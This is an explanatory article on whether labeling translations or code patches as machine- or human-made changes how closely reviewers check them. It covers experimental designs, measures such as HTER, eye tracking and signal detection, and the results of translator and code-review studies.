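# How labeling work as machine-generated affects the way reviewers check it

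## What is a provenance label, and how can its effect be separated from the quality of the work?

A provenance label is a statement telling a reviewer whether a person or a machine produced the work. It might be a comment above a block of code naming the AI tool that wrote it, or a note in a translator's instructions saying that the text was machine-translated. The statement can be true or false. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on running AI programming tools, points out that a label only records where the work came from, so somebody still has to check it for faults.

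Reviewers now receive a great deal of machine-generated work. Codex, a programming agent from OpenAI, opened more than 400,000 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) on the code-hosting site GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Reviewers often know, or think they know, where such work came from. Testing whether this changes their scrutiny, meaning the effort and care they put into checking, requires an experiment that varies the label and keeps everything else the same, which is hard to do.

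### Checking translations and checking code

In revision, a second translator checks and corrects a human translation. Li and Daems (2025) note in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality...?* (NMT is neural machine translation, HT human translation) that the international standard for translation services, ISO 17100, calls for this step. According to do Carmo and Moorkens in *Differentiating editing, post-editing, and revision*, a translator mostly writes, whereas a reviser mostly reads, hoping to approve the existing text and typing only when they find a problem.

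Post-editing is the same check on a machine translation. The translation industry tends to treat it as a cheap kind of revision. Do Carmo and Moorkens disagree. They see the machine's output as only suggestions, and they consider the post-editor, who may delete a whole sentence and rewrite it from scratch, to be still translating.

Errors that read smoothly are easy to miss in either job. Fischer and Läubli (2020) give an invented example in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* A German sentence about a piece of software promises an identification number for certain changes, "including entry and exit". The English version is fluent and grammatical but omits that phrase. A reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the English with the German, and a customer who doesn't read German can't notice it if the reviewer skips that step.

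In code review, a reviewer reads a patch, which is a proposed change to existing code, and approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. On some platforms, participants can also attach a small ready-made correction that others accept or reject in one step. *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, by Huang, Leach and colleagues, calls code review a critical step in software quality assurance, and one open to human bias, including bias about who wrote the code. The faults that matter most here occur in valid code that does the wrong thing, such as a formula with the wrong variable. The program runs, but its users get wrong answers until someone traces the cause. Earlier research cited in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, by Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), found that only about 15% of the changes that come out of review are functional repairs,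 and the rest involve structure, documentation and the like, so a reviewer can do a lot of work without catching a bug.

### Why real machine work and real human work make a poor comparison

The obvious test would give reviewers some machine work and some human work, label each truthfully, and see which gets the closer check. Its result would mix two things together. Write S(work, label) for the scrutiny that a piece of work receives under a given label. Then:

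S(machine work, "machine") − S(human work, "human")
= [S(machine work, "machine") − S(machine work, "human")]
+ [S(machine work, "human") − S(human work, "human")]

When labels are truthful, a researcher can observe only the top line. The middle line is the effect of the label, since the work stays fixed and only the label changes. In the bottom line, the label is fixed and the work changes. If the two effects have opposite signs, they may cancel, and a label with a strong effect would appear to have none.

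Differences between machine and human work are large enough to matter. Machine translations tend to use a narrower vocabulary than human ones and to follow the sentence structure of the original more closely, according to research that Li and Daems review. Equalizing the number of errors is not enough to make the texts comparable. In their own experiment, Li and Daems chose machine and human translations with similar error counts, then corrected one slip in a machine version so that every text had eight errors with the same total severity. The kinds of error still differed. The machine version of the literary text had twice as many accuracy errors, where the meaning is wrong, as the human version. Such errors are easier to spot than clumsy phrasing, so a reviser could correct more of them without being any more careful.

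Code presents the same difficulty. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* summarizes research in which AI-written code was wordier than human code, and its accompanying messages described the change more than they explained the reasons for it. Field studies disagree on whether AI pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones, and on whether projects accept them more or less often. Much of this research uses one shared dataset, and the results change direction depending on the choice of coding agents, projects and cut-offs. Such records can describe what happens to AI code, but nobody varied the label in them.

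Surveys of trust in AI tools don't establish how a provenance label affects reviewers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that research on trust in AI-generated code has mainly covered developers who use a tool while writing, and a reviewer judging someone else's finished submission is in a different position.

### The same work under different labels

To separate the label's effect from the quality of the work, researchers can keep the work identical and change only what they tell reviewers about its origin. Differences in quality then can't explain differences in how reviewers check it. Researchers use two versions of this method, and a third that does the reverse by keeping the label the same and changing the work.

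In a separate-groups design, different people see the same work under different labels. Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues (2019), in *Do translator trainees trust machine translation?*, gave 47 students the same English translation of two Italian university course descriptions. They told 23 that it was machine output for post-editing and 24 that it was a human translation for revision. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) used this design with 385 participants, who had to accept or reject a proposed code correction labeled "human" or "AI". The experiment also varied the code's complexity and controlled for whether the correction was right.

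Because no participant sees both labels, few have reason to suspect that the study is testing the label's effect. However, the groups contain different people. In the translation experiment, about 70% of the students in the "machine" group had Italian as their first language, against 79% in the "human" group. Small imbalances like this are unavoidable with a few dozen participants. People also vary widely in how fast and how heavily they edit, and these differences can mask a modest label effect.

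**Rotation.** Each person sees both labels, on different items, and the researcher rotates the pairing. Take two texts and two groups of reviewers. Suppose that text A needs 10 minutes of checking and text B needs 14, that the people in group 2 happen to be two minutes slower on everything, and that a "machine" label adds one minute. These invented figures produce the following times:

| | Text A | Text B |
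|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | "machine": 11 minutes | "human": 14 minutes |
| Group 2 | "human": 12 minutes | "machine": 17 minutes |

Averaging across the groups gives 14 minutes under "machine" (11 and 17) and 13 under "human" (14 and 12), so the label added one minute. Each text and each group appears once under each label, so differences between the texts and between the groups cancel. Either group alone would be misleading because text B is harder. Group 1 was three minutes faster under "machine" because it read text B under "human", while group 2 read text B under "machine" and was five minutes slower.

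The cancellation works as long as one label does not affect how a reviewer treats the next item. Someone who has just seen a "machine" label may stay wary while reading the next text. Khojah and colleagues, who rotated labels across four Python files and 32 software practitioners, used eight orders and included both order and this carryover in their statistical model. All of the code was human-written. Some passages had a header attributing them to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, and the comparison passages had no label. The researchers had told participants that company policy required a label on generated code, so a missing label implied a human author. The header also included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code. Unlabeled passages had no such description, so an effect of the header could be partly due to the extra text.

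Li and Daems used a similar grid of two texts and two groups, but they rotated the real source of the texts and gave no label. Their study therefore tests the effect of the source rather than the effect of a label.

One study design varies the work but gives all of it the same label. Fischer and Läubli gave ten professional translators documents in which half the segments came from a human translator and half from a machine, and told them that all of it was machine translation. Any difference in how the translators treated the two halves must come from the text, since they believed both had the same origin. This design alone cannot measure the effect of the label, because no one checks the same segments under a different label.

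The most complete design varies both the true source of the text and its stated source. Li and Daems describe an experiment by Joke Daems and Lieve Macken in which some translators who thought they were revising had received machine output, and some who thought they were post-editing had received a human translation. With all four combinations of true and stated source, a researcher can also check whether the label matters more for one kind of text than for the other.

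In translation, though, the label usually also tells students which task they are doing: revision if a human translated the text, or post-editing if a machine did. Students learn different habits for each. Scansani and colleagues gave both groups the same instructions, which were to deliver a text fit to publish, keep as much of the existing translation as possible, and avoid over-editing. This removed one difference between the groups, but the students had still learned different things about each task and had practiced revision more.

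### What the label might do

If reviewers distrust machines, a "machine" label should make them check the work more closely. Fischer and Läubli expected translators to be harsher on anything they took for machine output, because many translators have a low opinion of it. Programmers' distrust also matters in practice. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) hope that their work will help designers of automatic repair tools win developers' trust, so that the tools get used. Extra scrutiny may not be useful, however. Scansani and colleagues point out that a translator who distrusts a text is likely to waste time on needless searches and change things that were already right.

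The label could equally lower scrutiny. A reviewer who thinks machines are reliable has less reason to look hard, and even a skeptic may assume the job requires less work. Do Carmo and Moorkens quote an estimate that post-editing machine translation pays on average 60% to 65% of the full rate per word. The work also comes with tight deadlines and pressure not to over-correct, so a translator who is told that a text is machine translation may assume they are expected to do less. In code review, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* started from the hypothesis that reviewers facing difficult code rely on mental shortcuts and on whatever suggestion is available, and that the stated source of the suggestion may affect how much they do so.

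It is also possible that the label changes reviewers' opinions of a text but not how they check it. A reviewer told that a machine wrote a text might rate it lower, yet make the same corrections in the same time as a colleague who believed a person wrote it. An experiment would need to collect both ratings and edits to detect this. Khojah and colleagues recommend comparing what reviewers report about their own trust and care with a record of what they did, rather than relying on the reports alone.

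Each of these predictions can hold in a different setting. One reviewer may also fit two of them, by looking longer at machine-generated work but still accepting its errors. The last prediction is the easiest to support by accident, because an experiment too small to detect a change in checking will find none.

### Deception, and what happens when it fails

The identical-work design, which shows two groups the same work under opposite labels, requires deception because only one label can be true. A milder version tells one group the true origin and the other group nothing, roughly as in a laboratory study of 28 developers that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes. The uninformed reviewers may still guess the origin, and their guess can influence them as a label would. Fischer and Läubli deceived their translators partly to prevent this. If the translators had known that the text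 mixed human and machine segments, they might have concentrated on telling them apart, especially since many in the profession fear that a machine will replace them.

A false label has to be believable, so researchers prepare their material carefully. Scansani and colleagues checked machine output for mistakes typical of machine translation and had three evaluators judge every sentence, so that the text could pass as human. They told the students, accurately, that the study compared post-editing with revision. Khojah and colleagues instead presented human-written code as LLM-generated. They took code from before October 2021, ahead of the release of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, to be sure that people had written it, and used a pilot study to find passages that reviewers would plausibly attribute to an LLM. They credited these to a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, so that experience with a real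 product would not affect the result, and their invitations mentioned a code review study without mentioning LLMs.

When some participants realize the label is false, the measured effect usually shrinks. Suppose the label adds 12 seconds of checking for those who believe it and nothing for those who do not. If a quarter do not believe it, the average effect drops to nine seconds. Inattention also shrinks the effect, because a label can do little to reviewers who skim past it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports an online experiment with a sham AI system in which 75 participants, about a fifth, could not correctly answer three questions about the system description they had just read.

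Suspicion can also distort a comparison in ways that are harder to correct. Stiff, literal phrasing fits a "machine" label better than a "human" one, so participants may doubt the label only in the "human" group. Excluding the doubters afterward then leaves two groups that are no longer alike. Participants who work out the purpose of the study may also make a show of checking more carefully whenever they see the word "machine", which would inflate the effect.

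Some researchers check afterward for signs that reviewers doubted the label. Fischer and Läubli read their translators' optional comments and found no hint that anyone had noticed the mixture of human and machine text; one translator complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment that a person had written. These comments suggest that the translators believed the label, but any who had doubts had no particular reason to write them down. It is better to ask reviewers directly, at the end of the session, whether they believed the label. Otherwise a finding of no effect is hard to interpret, because reviewers may have either ignored the label or never believed it.

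## How is scrutiny measured, and what does each measure miss?

Researchers cannot observe scrutiny directly, so they infer it from what reviewers edit, how long they take, where they look, what they decide, how they rate the work and which errors they find. A label can change one of these measures without changing the others, and two of them can move in opposite directions for the same reviewer.

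### Edits

In translation, a common measure of editing is HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate), the number of edits that separate the original translation from the edited version, as a percentage of the number of words in the edited version. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, as does moving a run of words of any length.

Scansani and colleagues gave their students course descriptions that included the line "Haloalkane reactions (metal reaction, elimination reaction)". The students' glossary called for "alkyl halides" instead of "haloalkane", so the corrected line is "Alkyl halides reactions (metal reactions, elimination reactions)". The correction takes four edits: replace "Haloalkane" with "Alkyl", insert "halides", and make "reaction" plural twice. HTER is the number of edits divided by the seven words in the corrected line, which is 4/7, or about 57%.

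A needless rewrite can score just as high. Suppose a reviser changes the correct sentence "The course begins in the first semester" to "The module starts during the first term" purely as a matter of taste. Four edits over seven words again give a score of 57.

Two corrections of the same error can also get very different scores. Another line in the students' text read "The requirement to take the test is to have taken the Microbiology", with the last word missing. Adding "examination" is one edit over 13 words, for a score of about 8. One student instead rewrote the sentence as "Only the students who passed the Microbiology test can take the exam", which scores at least 50.

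These problems arise partly because HTER began as a way to grade translation systems. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, coached their editors to make as few changes as possible. They warned that editors without that goal would produce much higher scores, which would no longer reflect the minimum repair the text needed. When editing is minimal, a high score points to a bad translation. In a labeling experiment, the translation stays the same and the score is used to measure the editor, so personal habits and preferences affect the results much more.

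Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Snover and colleagues, for example, count punctuation marks as words. Counting the two brackets and the comma brings the corrected chemistry line to ten units and lowers its score from 57 to 40.

HTER also compares only the starting text with the final one. If a reviser leaves a sentence unchanged, it scores zero whether they spent three minutes confirming that a technical term was right or never looked at the sentence.

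Edit scores are easier to interpret when researchers know in advance which sentences need work. Scansani and colleagues used 60 sentences, half of them correct and half needing edits, and analyzed the two halves separately. Any edit to a correct sentence is needless, so a higher score on those sentences shows over-editing. On the faulty sentences, a higher score could mean that revisers found more errors or that they rewrote more than necessary.

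### What the edits achieve

Researchers can learn more by classifying each edit by its effect on the text. Li and Daems had two experienced translators do this with six categories. When a passage contains an error, a necessary change repairs it, an underrevision changes the passage without properly repairing it, and a missed necessary change leaves the error in place. When a passage has no error, a change can be an improvement, a hyperrevision (needless but harmless) or an overrevision, which introduces a new error.

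Joke Daems and Lieve Macken devised a formula that turns some of these categories into a single score for revision quality:

revision quality = (weight of errors corrected − weight of errors introduced) / total weight of errors in the text

A critical error has a weight of 2 and a minor one a weight of 1. Each text in Li and Daems's experiment had eight errors with a total weight of 14, so six were critical and two were minor. A reviser who corrects four critical errors and one minor error removes a weight of 9. If they also introduce one critical error, their score is (9 − 2)/14 = 0.5. Correcting everything and introducing nothing would score 1, and a reviser who introduces more weight than they remove scores below zero.

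This score reflects the quality of the finished text better than HTER does, but it is still an incomplete measure of scrutiny. Someone who corrects errors with a weight of 7 and introduces none also scores 0.5, although they found less. Hyperrevisions don't change the score, even if a reviser wastes an hour on harmless rewording. An underrevision earns no credit, even though the reviser may have noticed that something was wrong. The score also depends on the judges, who must decide whether a change is harmful or merely unnecessary and should do so without knowing which label the reviser saw.

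The score is also coarse because each text contains so few errors. Each critical error changes it by 0.14, so one lucky catch noticeably changes a reviser's result.

### Time

The time a reviewer spends is easy to record, but it is hard to tell how they used it. A long pause may mean careful checking, a search for a term, slow typing or a wandering mind. Time also depends partly on what the reviewer finds. Someone who notices five errors has to correct them, and will take longer than an equally careful colleague who happens to miss them.

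Scansani and colleagues point out that the amount of editing and the time spent on it can diverge. Their students were not chemists or pharmacists, so a long search for a technical term would reflect unfamiliarity with the subject rather than distrust of the translation. Replacing a word with a preferred synonym takes seconds but raises the edit rate (HTER).

Reading speed also depends on what people think they are reading. Tomczak-Łukaszewska (2025), in *Spotlight on the reader*, describes an experiment by Rolf Zwaan with excerpts that could pass as either news or literature. Participants who believed they were reading literature read more slowly and paid more attention to the wording, while those who believed they were reading news concentrated on the chain of events. This is close to a provenance experiment, but the slower participants were reading differently rather than looking for mistakes.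 In other research that Tomczak-Łukaszewska reviews, people took roughly twice as long to read a text when they were going to translate it as when they only had to understand it. A provenance label that also tells translators which task they are doing could therefore change their reading time without changing how much they trust the text.

Time limits can hide a label's effect on how long reviewers want to spend checking work. Huang and colleagues, who studied reviewers in a brain scanner, showed each pull request for 25 seconds. If a label made someone want two minutes instead of one, the experiment could not have recorded the difference.

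### Gaze

Eye tracking can show where reviewers spend some of their time. An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye and uses the reflection to estimate where on the screen the reviewer is looking. Software then divides the recording into fixations, when the eye pauses for around 200 to 300 milliseconds, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Researchers mark out areas of interest, such as a code change and its tests, and add up the fixation time in each.

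To interpret these figures, researchers rely on the eye-mind assumption that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at, so more fixations and longer ones indicate more mental effort. Research on reading provides good evidence for this, as readers look longer at rare or unpredictable words. Hvelplund (2014), in *Eye Tracking and the Translation Process*, considers the assumption reasonable for translation, partly because translating is demanding and minds wander more during simple or automatic tasks. This defense is weaker for a reviewer going through a long text that is mostly correct.

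Even an attentive person may be thinking about something other than the word in view. A translator looking at a German word may already be considering English equivalents, and Hvelplund cites research suggesting that attention can run up to 250 milliseconds ahead of the eye. Fixation length also depends on the activity. He quotes averages of 225 milliseconds for silent reading, 275 for reading aloud and 400 for reading while typing. A reviewer who types more corrections may therefore have longer fixations just because of the typing, in which case the gaze data would add nothing to the edit count.

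Using gaze to measure trust requires an assumption about how distrust changes eye movements. Bertram and colleagues hypothesized that programmers who distrust a patch search it less efficiently, with more and longer fixations and shorter saccades. But elsewhere in the paper they treat longer saccades as a sign of greater effort, so if distrust makes reviewers work harder, their saccades should lengthen instead. Researchers could then interpret either result as evidence of distrust unless they commit to a prediction beforehand.

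Tomczak-Łukaszewska links saccade length to word recognition, an early stage of reading, and rereading to the later work of putting the meaning together. Rereading may be the more useful sign of checking, because many serious errors are in the meaning of a passage whose individual words look fine. But rereading is still ambiguous, since people also reread sentences that are badly written or that they have lost track of.

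Eye-tracking recordings can be wrong. Researchers have to choose how long and how steady a gaze must be to count as a fixation, and Hvelplund reports a case in which changing this setting changed which part of the screen had the longest fixations. Most eye trackers used in translation research also lose track of the eyes when a person looks down at the keyboard or a printed dictionary. One participant in Hvelplund's earlier research had average fixations of 201, 235 and 314 milliseconds in three sessions, which look normal, but the tracker had detected fixations during less than 2% of each session.

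Another problem is drift, a growing gap between where someone is looking and where the tracker places their gaze. With code, a small drift can move a fixation to the wrong line. Grabinger, Al Madi and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Cookbook for Eye Tracking in Software Engineering* that methods for correcting drift in ordinary text often assume that people read in order, whereas programmers jump back and forth. Most methods designed for code are still less than 70% accurate. It is therefore safer to compare large areas, such as a whole file of code and a whole file of tests, than single lines.

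Eye tracking also produces many possible measures, and testing them all makes false positives more likely. If a label has no effect and researchers test six unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, they have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference. Gaze measures tend to be correlated, so the exact figure differs, but a single striking result among many still needs to be replicated.

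### Ratings

Ratings record what reviewers think of the work, or at least what they are willing to say. Bertram and colleagues asked programmers to rate a patch's overall quality, functionality, readability and style, and their trust in its source for critical tasks. Some of these ratings differed with the label, even though acceptance, accuracy and time did not differ significantly. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the label changed the reviews' outcome.

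People can also be unaware of what influences them. Participants in the brain-scanner experiment by Huang and colleagues acknowledged a bias against machines but not one related to gender. Yet they spent less time on pull requests labeled as a woman's work and were more likely to accept them. Asking reviewers is therefore a poor way to find out whether a label affected them.

Opinions about quality are also not always accurate. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research that found that what people said made a patch easy to maintain differed from what actually did. If a "machine" label lowers a readability rating, the reviewer may have found the code harder to read, or may just expect machine-written code to be unreadable. A timed comprehension test on the same code could help distinguish these possibilities.

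### Acceptance

In code review, the most obvious outcome to measure is whether the reviewer accepts the patch. But researchers can infer little about scrutiny from an acceptance rate unless they know which patches were faulty.

A change in acceptance rate doesn't show whether a label improved the review. Suppose reviewers are given 100 patches, half of them faulty, and accept 60 when the patches are labeled human-written but 50 when they are labeled machine-generated. The acceptance rate falls by ten percentage points whether the ten extra rejections are all faulty patches, which makes the review better, or all correct ones, which makes it worse.

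*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, the experiment with 385 participants, avoids this problem by sorting each decision according to whether the proposed correction was right:

| | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | appropriate compliance | over-compliance |
| Reviewer rejects | under-compliance | appropriate compliance |

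Studies should report over-compliance (accepting faulty suggestions) and under-compliance (rejecting correct ones) separately, because a combined score can hide a label's effect. If a label leads reviewers to reject five more faulty suggestions and five more correct ones, the total number of appropriate decisions stays the same even though the reviewers' behavior has changed.

Passing the available tests does not show that a patch is correct. Bertram and colleagues note that automatic program repair software often produces patches that pass these tests without properly fixing the fault. The planned study *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* addresses this risk by examining whether human reviewers recognize possibly incorrect fixes from such software.

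An accept-or-reject decision also doesn't record the reviewer's reasons. A reviewer who misses the fault in a patch but rejects it because they dislike its variable names is still credited with an appropriate decision. Asking reviewers to point to the problem would reveal this.

### Errors caught

The share of errors that reviewers find is the measure closest to the purpose of checking. Researchers can plant errors in the work or list the existing ones in advance, then count how many each reviewer catches. But if they count only the errors caught, a reviewer who challenges every line will get a perfect score despite also objecting to the correct lines.

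To deal with this, researchers need two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer challenges, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that they challenge. From these, signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, calculates two separate quantities. Discrimination, written d′, is how well the reviewer tells faulty work from sound work. Response bias, written c, is their general readiness to object or to accept:

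d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(20%) is about −0.84. A d′ of zero means the reviewer challenges sound items as often as faulty ones. A positive c means the reviewer leans toward accepting, and a negative c means they lean toward objecting.

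The following figures are invented. They show what could happen when a "machine" label is added to work that previously had no label:

| | Errors caught | Sound items challenged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Labeled "machine" | 70% | 28% | 1.11 | 0.03 |

With the label, reviewers catch more errors only because they challenge more of everything. Their discrimination, or ability to tell errors from correct work, has hardly changed, while their response bias has fallen almost to zero. The number of errors caught doesn't separate these two effects, so on that measure alone the label looks like a clear success.

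The calculation assumes that the suspiciousness of items follows a bell curve, with the same spread for faulty items as for sound ones. It also fails when a reviewer catches all the errors or none, because z is then infinite. This happens easily when a text contains only a few errors. Researchers can adjust the rates slightly or pool the results of several reviewers, but a longer test with more errors is better.

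A change in response bias can still be worthwhile if a missed error would do serious harm. The number of needless objections it adds for each extra error caught depends on how common errors are. In a batch of 1,000 items with 100 faulty ones, the invented label would lead reviewers to catch 10 more errors and object to 72 more sound items. If half the items were faulty, they would catch 50 more errors and object to 40 more sound items.

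## Do translators change more when told that a machine wrote the text?

The available experiments give little reason to think that translators change more when told a machine wrote the text. In an experiment with 47 students, the label had no detectable effect on how much they edited. In a later experiment, professional translators changed a machine translation less when they thought a machine had written it than when they thought a person had. Fischer and Läubli had expected translators to treat supposed machine output more harshly.

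### One translation, two labels

Scansani and colleagues tested whether translators trust machine translation. In a 2019 industry survey they cite, 20% of respondents called the technology a negative trend and 30% called it a positive one. The researchers looked for distrust in the changes people made to a text instead of asking for more opinions.

The participants were master's students in specialized translation at the University of Bologna. All had advanced English, and more than 90% had never revised or post-edited professionally. A neural machine translation system had translated the two course descriptions, about 670 words of Italian on chemistry and pharmacy, and the researchers edited the English slightly so that it had equal numbers of correct and faulty sentences. The 23 students who were told that a machine had translated the text were therefore told essentially the truth, while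 the other 24 were falsely told that a human had translated it.

The faults in this text were fairly mild. Three evaluators classified the sentences by majority vote as "correct", "incorrect" (the meaning comes across but something needs fixing) or "wrong" (the meaning does not come across), and rated none "wrong". The students had to find unsuitable terms, missing words and small grammar mistakes, so the experiment cannot show whether a label helps translators catch a sentence that means something different from the original.

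To isolate the label's effect, the researchers used a linear mixed model. It gives each student a personal baseline, because some people edit everything heavily, and each sentence a baseline of its own, because some sentences attract more edits than others. It then estimates how far the remaining differences go with the label, with the correctness of the sentence, and with the interaction between them, meaning that the label has one effect on correct sentences and another on faulty ones. One model covered HTER, the edit rate, and another covered speed. They produced these estimates:

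| | "Human" label | "Machine" label |
|---|---|---|
| HTER, correct sentences | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| HTER, faulty sentences | 25.4 | 23.6 |
| Words per second, correct sentences | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Words per second, faulty sentences | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The students edited faulty sentences far more than correct ones (p < 0.0001), but the label had no significant effect on editing (p = 0.6). Students who saw the "machine" label made about one more edit per 60 words in correct sentences and slightly fewer edits in faulty ones. These differences almost exactly cancelled out, so the average HTER was 16.3 under both labels.

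These estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of the label. Scansani and colleagues give no margins of error, but the p-values allow a rough calculation. The average difference is so close to zero that its p-value would normally be near 1, so the reported 0.6 probably belongs to the gap of 1.7 or 1.8 points on one type of sentence. If so, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points either way. The "human" group scored only 7.3 on correct sentences, so the experiment might have produced these figures even if the "machine" label had doubled the amount of editing on those sentences or cut it by more than half.

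The interaction came closer to significance (p = 0.14). Among students who thought a person had written the text, HTER was 18.1 points higher on faulty sentences than on correct ones. Among those who thought a machine had written it, the gap was 14.6 points. If real, that 3.5-point difference would suggest that the "machine" label made students worse at telling faulty sentences from correct ones, since they would be changing correct sentences more and faulty ones less. But a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 8 points, so chance could easily have produced it. Even if the difference were real, this interpretation would be uncertain, because HTER on a faulty sentence also rises when someone fixes the error and then rewrites everything around it.

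### Speed

The paper is inconsistent about how much the groups' speeds differed on faulty sentences. The text gives a difference of 0.010 words per second, but the estimates in the table differ by 0.071. The table's figure fits the rest of the paper's argument, which treats this as the condition in which students worked most slowly.

At these speeds, a student in the "human" group spent roughly 22 seconds on a correct sentence of average length (about 11 words) and 23 on a faulty one, while a student in the "machine" group spent 18 and 28. Both groups needed about 23 minutes for the whole text. Neither the label nor its interaction with correctness had a significant effect on speed (p = 0.44 and 0.43).

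Taken at face value, these times point to a different conclusion from the edits. The "machine" group slowed down a lot at faulty sentences, as people do when they notice a problem, while the "human" group hardly slowed. The "machine" group also got through correct sentences faster despite editing them more, so many of those edits probably just swapped in a preferred word. Scansani and colleagues suggest that the students had less practice in post-editing than in revision. The students may have confirmed good sentences quickly because they knew post-editors are supposed to be fast, then taken longer to decide how to repair bad ones. This explanation is plausible, but the difference in times may just be noise.

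### Four sentences

Having found no overall effect, the researchers looked at sentences for which the two groups' edit rates differed most. They discuss four.

The most striking example is a chemistry sentence about haloalkane reactions, which needed a different term and two plurals. Fourteen of the 24 supposed revisers (58.3%) and eight of the 23 supposed post-editors (34.8%) fixed both problems. Scansani and colleagues infer that the revisers seem to have paid more attention. A standard test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.1, which would be weak evidence even if the researchers had picked the sentence in advance, but they picked it because the groups differed on it. With 30 faulty sentences to choose from, about three should show a gap this large by chance.

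Another faulty sentence lacked only the word "examination" at the end. According to the paper, 54% of revisers made several other edits to it, compared with 4.8% of post-editors. The second percentage must be a mistake, because no whole number of students out of 23 gives 4.8%. The post-editors' average HTER on this sentence was also 43.8, close to the revisers' 48.9. Adding only the missing word gives an HTER of about 8, so the average could not have been near 44 if only one post-editor had made other edits. The intended figure was probably 48% (11 of 23 post-editors, against 13 of 24 revisers), which would mean the two groups behaved almost identically.

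The evaluators judged the other two sentences correct, so the edits to them look needless. The "machine" group edited both more heavily. One was the heading "Drugs during pregnancy, in children and in the elderly", which equal numbers in each group left unchanged. Among those who changed it, supposed revisers mostly replaced a preposition, while supposed post-editors also replaced terms, so the averages were 17.3 for revisers and 25.6 for post-editors.

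The remaining sentence is less clear-cut. It said the course would discuss technical solutions "to reduce the use of solvents and their recycling", which could mean that students learn how to recycle less. Most supposed revisers left it unchanged (average 6.8), while most supposed post-editors reworked it (average 11.4). One post-editor wrote "solutions for solvent usage reduction and solvent recycling", which is clumsier but removes the ambiguity. The analysis counts this as an edit to a correct sentence, although a careful editor might well have wanted the change.

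### How much the students' result can support

Scansani and colleagues conclude that a new generation of trained translators may be less prejudiced against machine translation than one might expect. Their participants were already well disposed toward it. In a questionnaire before the experiment, none called machine translation useless to translators. This group had little distrust for a "machine" label to bring out, so the result doesn't show how translators who dislike the technology would react.

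The students may also not have believed the label. They had taken practical classes in machine translation and post-editing, so some of the 24 who were told they were revising a colleague's work may have recognized the style of machine translation. The researchers don't report checking afterward what the students had believed.

### Professionals with the wrong label

Joke Daems and Lieve Macken ran a fuller version of the experiment with professional translators working from English into Dutch, described in "Post-editing human translations and revising machine translations", a chapter in a 2020 book on revision and post-editing. Some translators got a true label and others a false one, for both human and machine translations, so Daems and Macken could measure the label's effect on each kind of text separately.

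The label made a clear difference with machine translations. Sánchez Castany's review of *Translation Revision and Post-editing* reports that translators made significantly more changes to a machine translation when revising it than when post-editing it. Many of these changes were matters of taste. Sánchez Ramos (2022), in another review of the book, adds that translators made such changes in both tasks.

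Some of the extra editing was a matter of taste, but some of it corrected errors. Li and Daems summarize the experiment as showing that machine translations presented as human work received the most changes and also improved the most. Harmless rewording does not raise Daems and Macken's quality score, so translators who believed they were revising a person's work must have removed more errors on balance.

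With human translations, the quality result went the other way. According to Sánchez Castany, these came out better when translators thought they were post-editing machine output. The pattern is therefore:

| Who really translated the text | Label that led to the better result |
|---|---|
| A person | "Machine" |
| A machine | "Human" |

Translators did better work on both human and machine translations when the label was false. This is awkward for the translation industry, which normally labels texts correctly when it asks translators to revise human translations or post-edit machine translations.

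The evidence for this crossover is still too limited to rely on heavily. The published summaries give its direction but not its size, and Sánchez Castany uses "significantly" for the number of changes, not for the differences in quality. The finding about changes to machine translations is firmer, and Li and Daems's account of the experiment and two separate ones agree on it.

Translators might make the extra changes because they understand the two tasks differently. A post-editor may only repair what the machine got wrong, whereas a reviser also considers whether the text reads well. Li and Daems cite a study by Macken and colleagues in which one person post-edited a literary translation and another then revised it. The post-editor mostly corrected machine errors, and the reviser mostly made preferential changes to style and coherence. But the order of work could also have produced this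 pattern, because the post-editor had already dealt with many of the errors before the reviser began.

This explanation also accounts for only half of the crossover. If post-editors do less, they should have done less for human translations too, yet those came out better. The translators may have compared the text more closely with the English because they expected a machine to make mistakes in meaning, but that would not explain why they didn't also do well with actual machine output, where such mistakes are more likely.

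Some evidence from students suggests that post-editing is a weaker check than revision. Li and Daems describe a 2023 study by Robert, Schrijver and Ureel in which trainee translators performed worse at post-editing than at revision, although both tasks drew on the same ability to detect problems. That study compared tasks rather than labels on an identical text, so it cannot show that believing a machine wrote the text lowered performance.

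### Do the two experiments conflict?

Both experiments directly compare machine translation labeled "human" with machine translation labeled "machine". The professionals made more changes under the "human" label, while the students' average was the same under both. The simplest of several possible explanations for this difference is that the student experiment was too imprecise to detect a moderate effect.

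The 47 students in that experiment each worked on 60 sentences, producing 2,820 observations, but each student saw only one label. More sentences per student give a better picture of how each one edits, but they don't add people to compare. The margin is about 6.5 points on an HTER of between 7 and 25, so even a difference that mattered in practice could go undetected. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about ten times as many students, or close to 500. Rotating the labels, so that each student saw both, would reduce it with fewer students.

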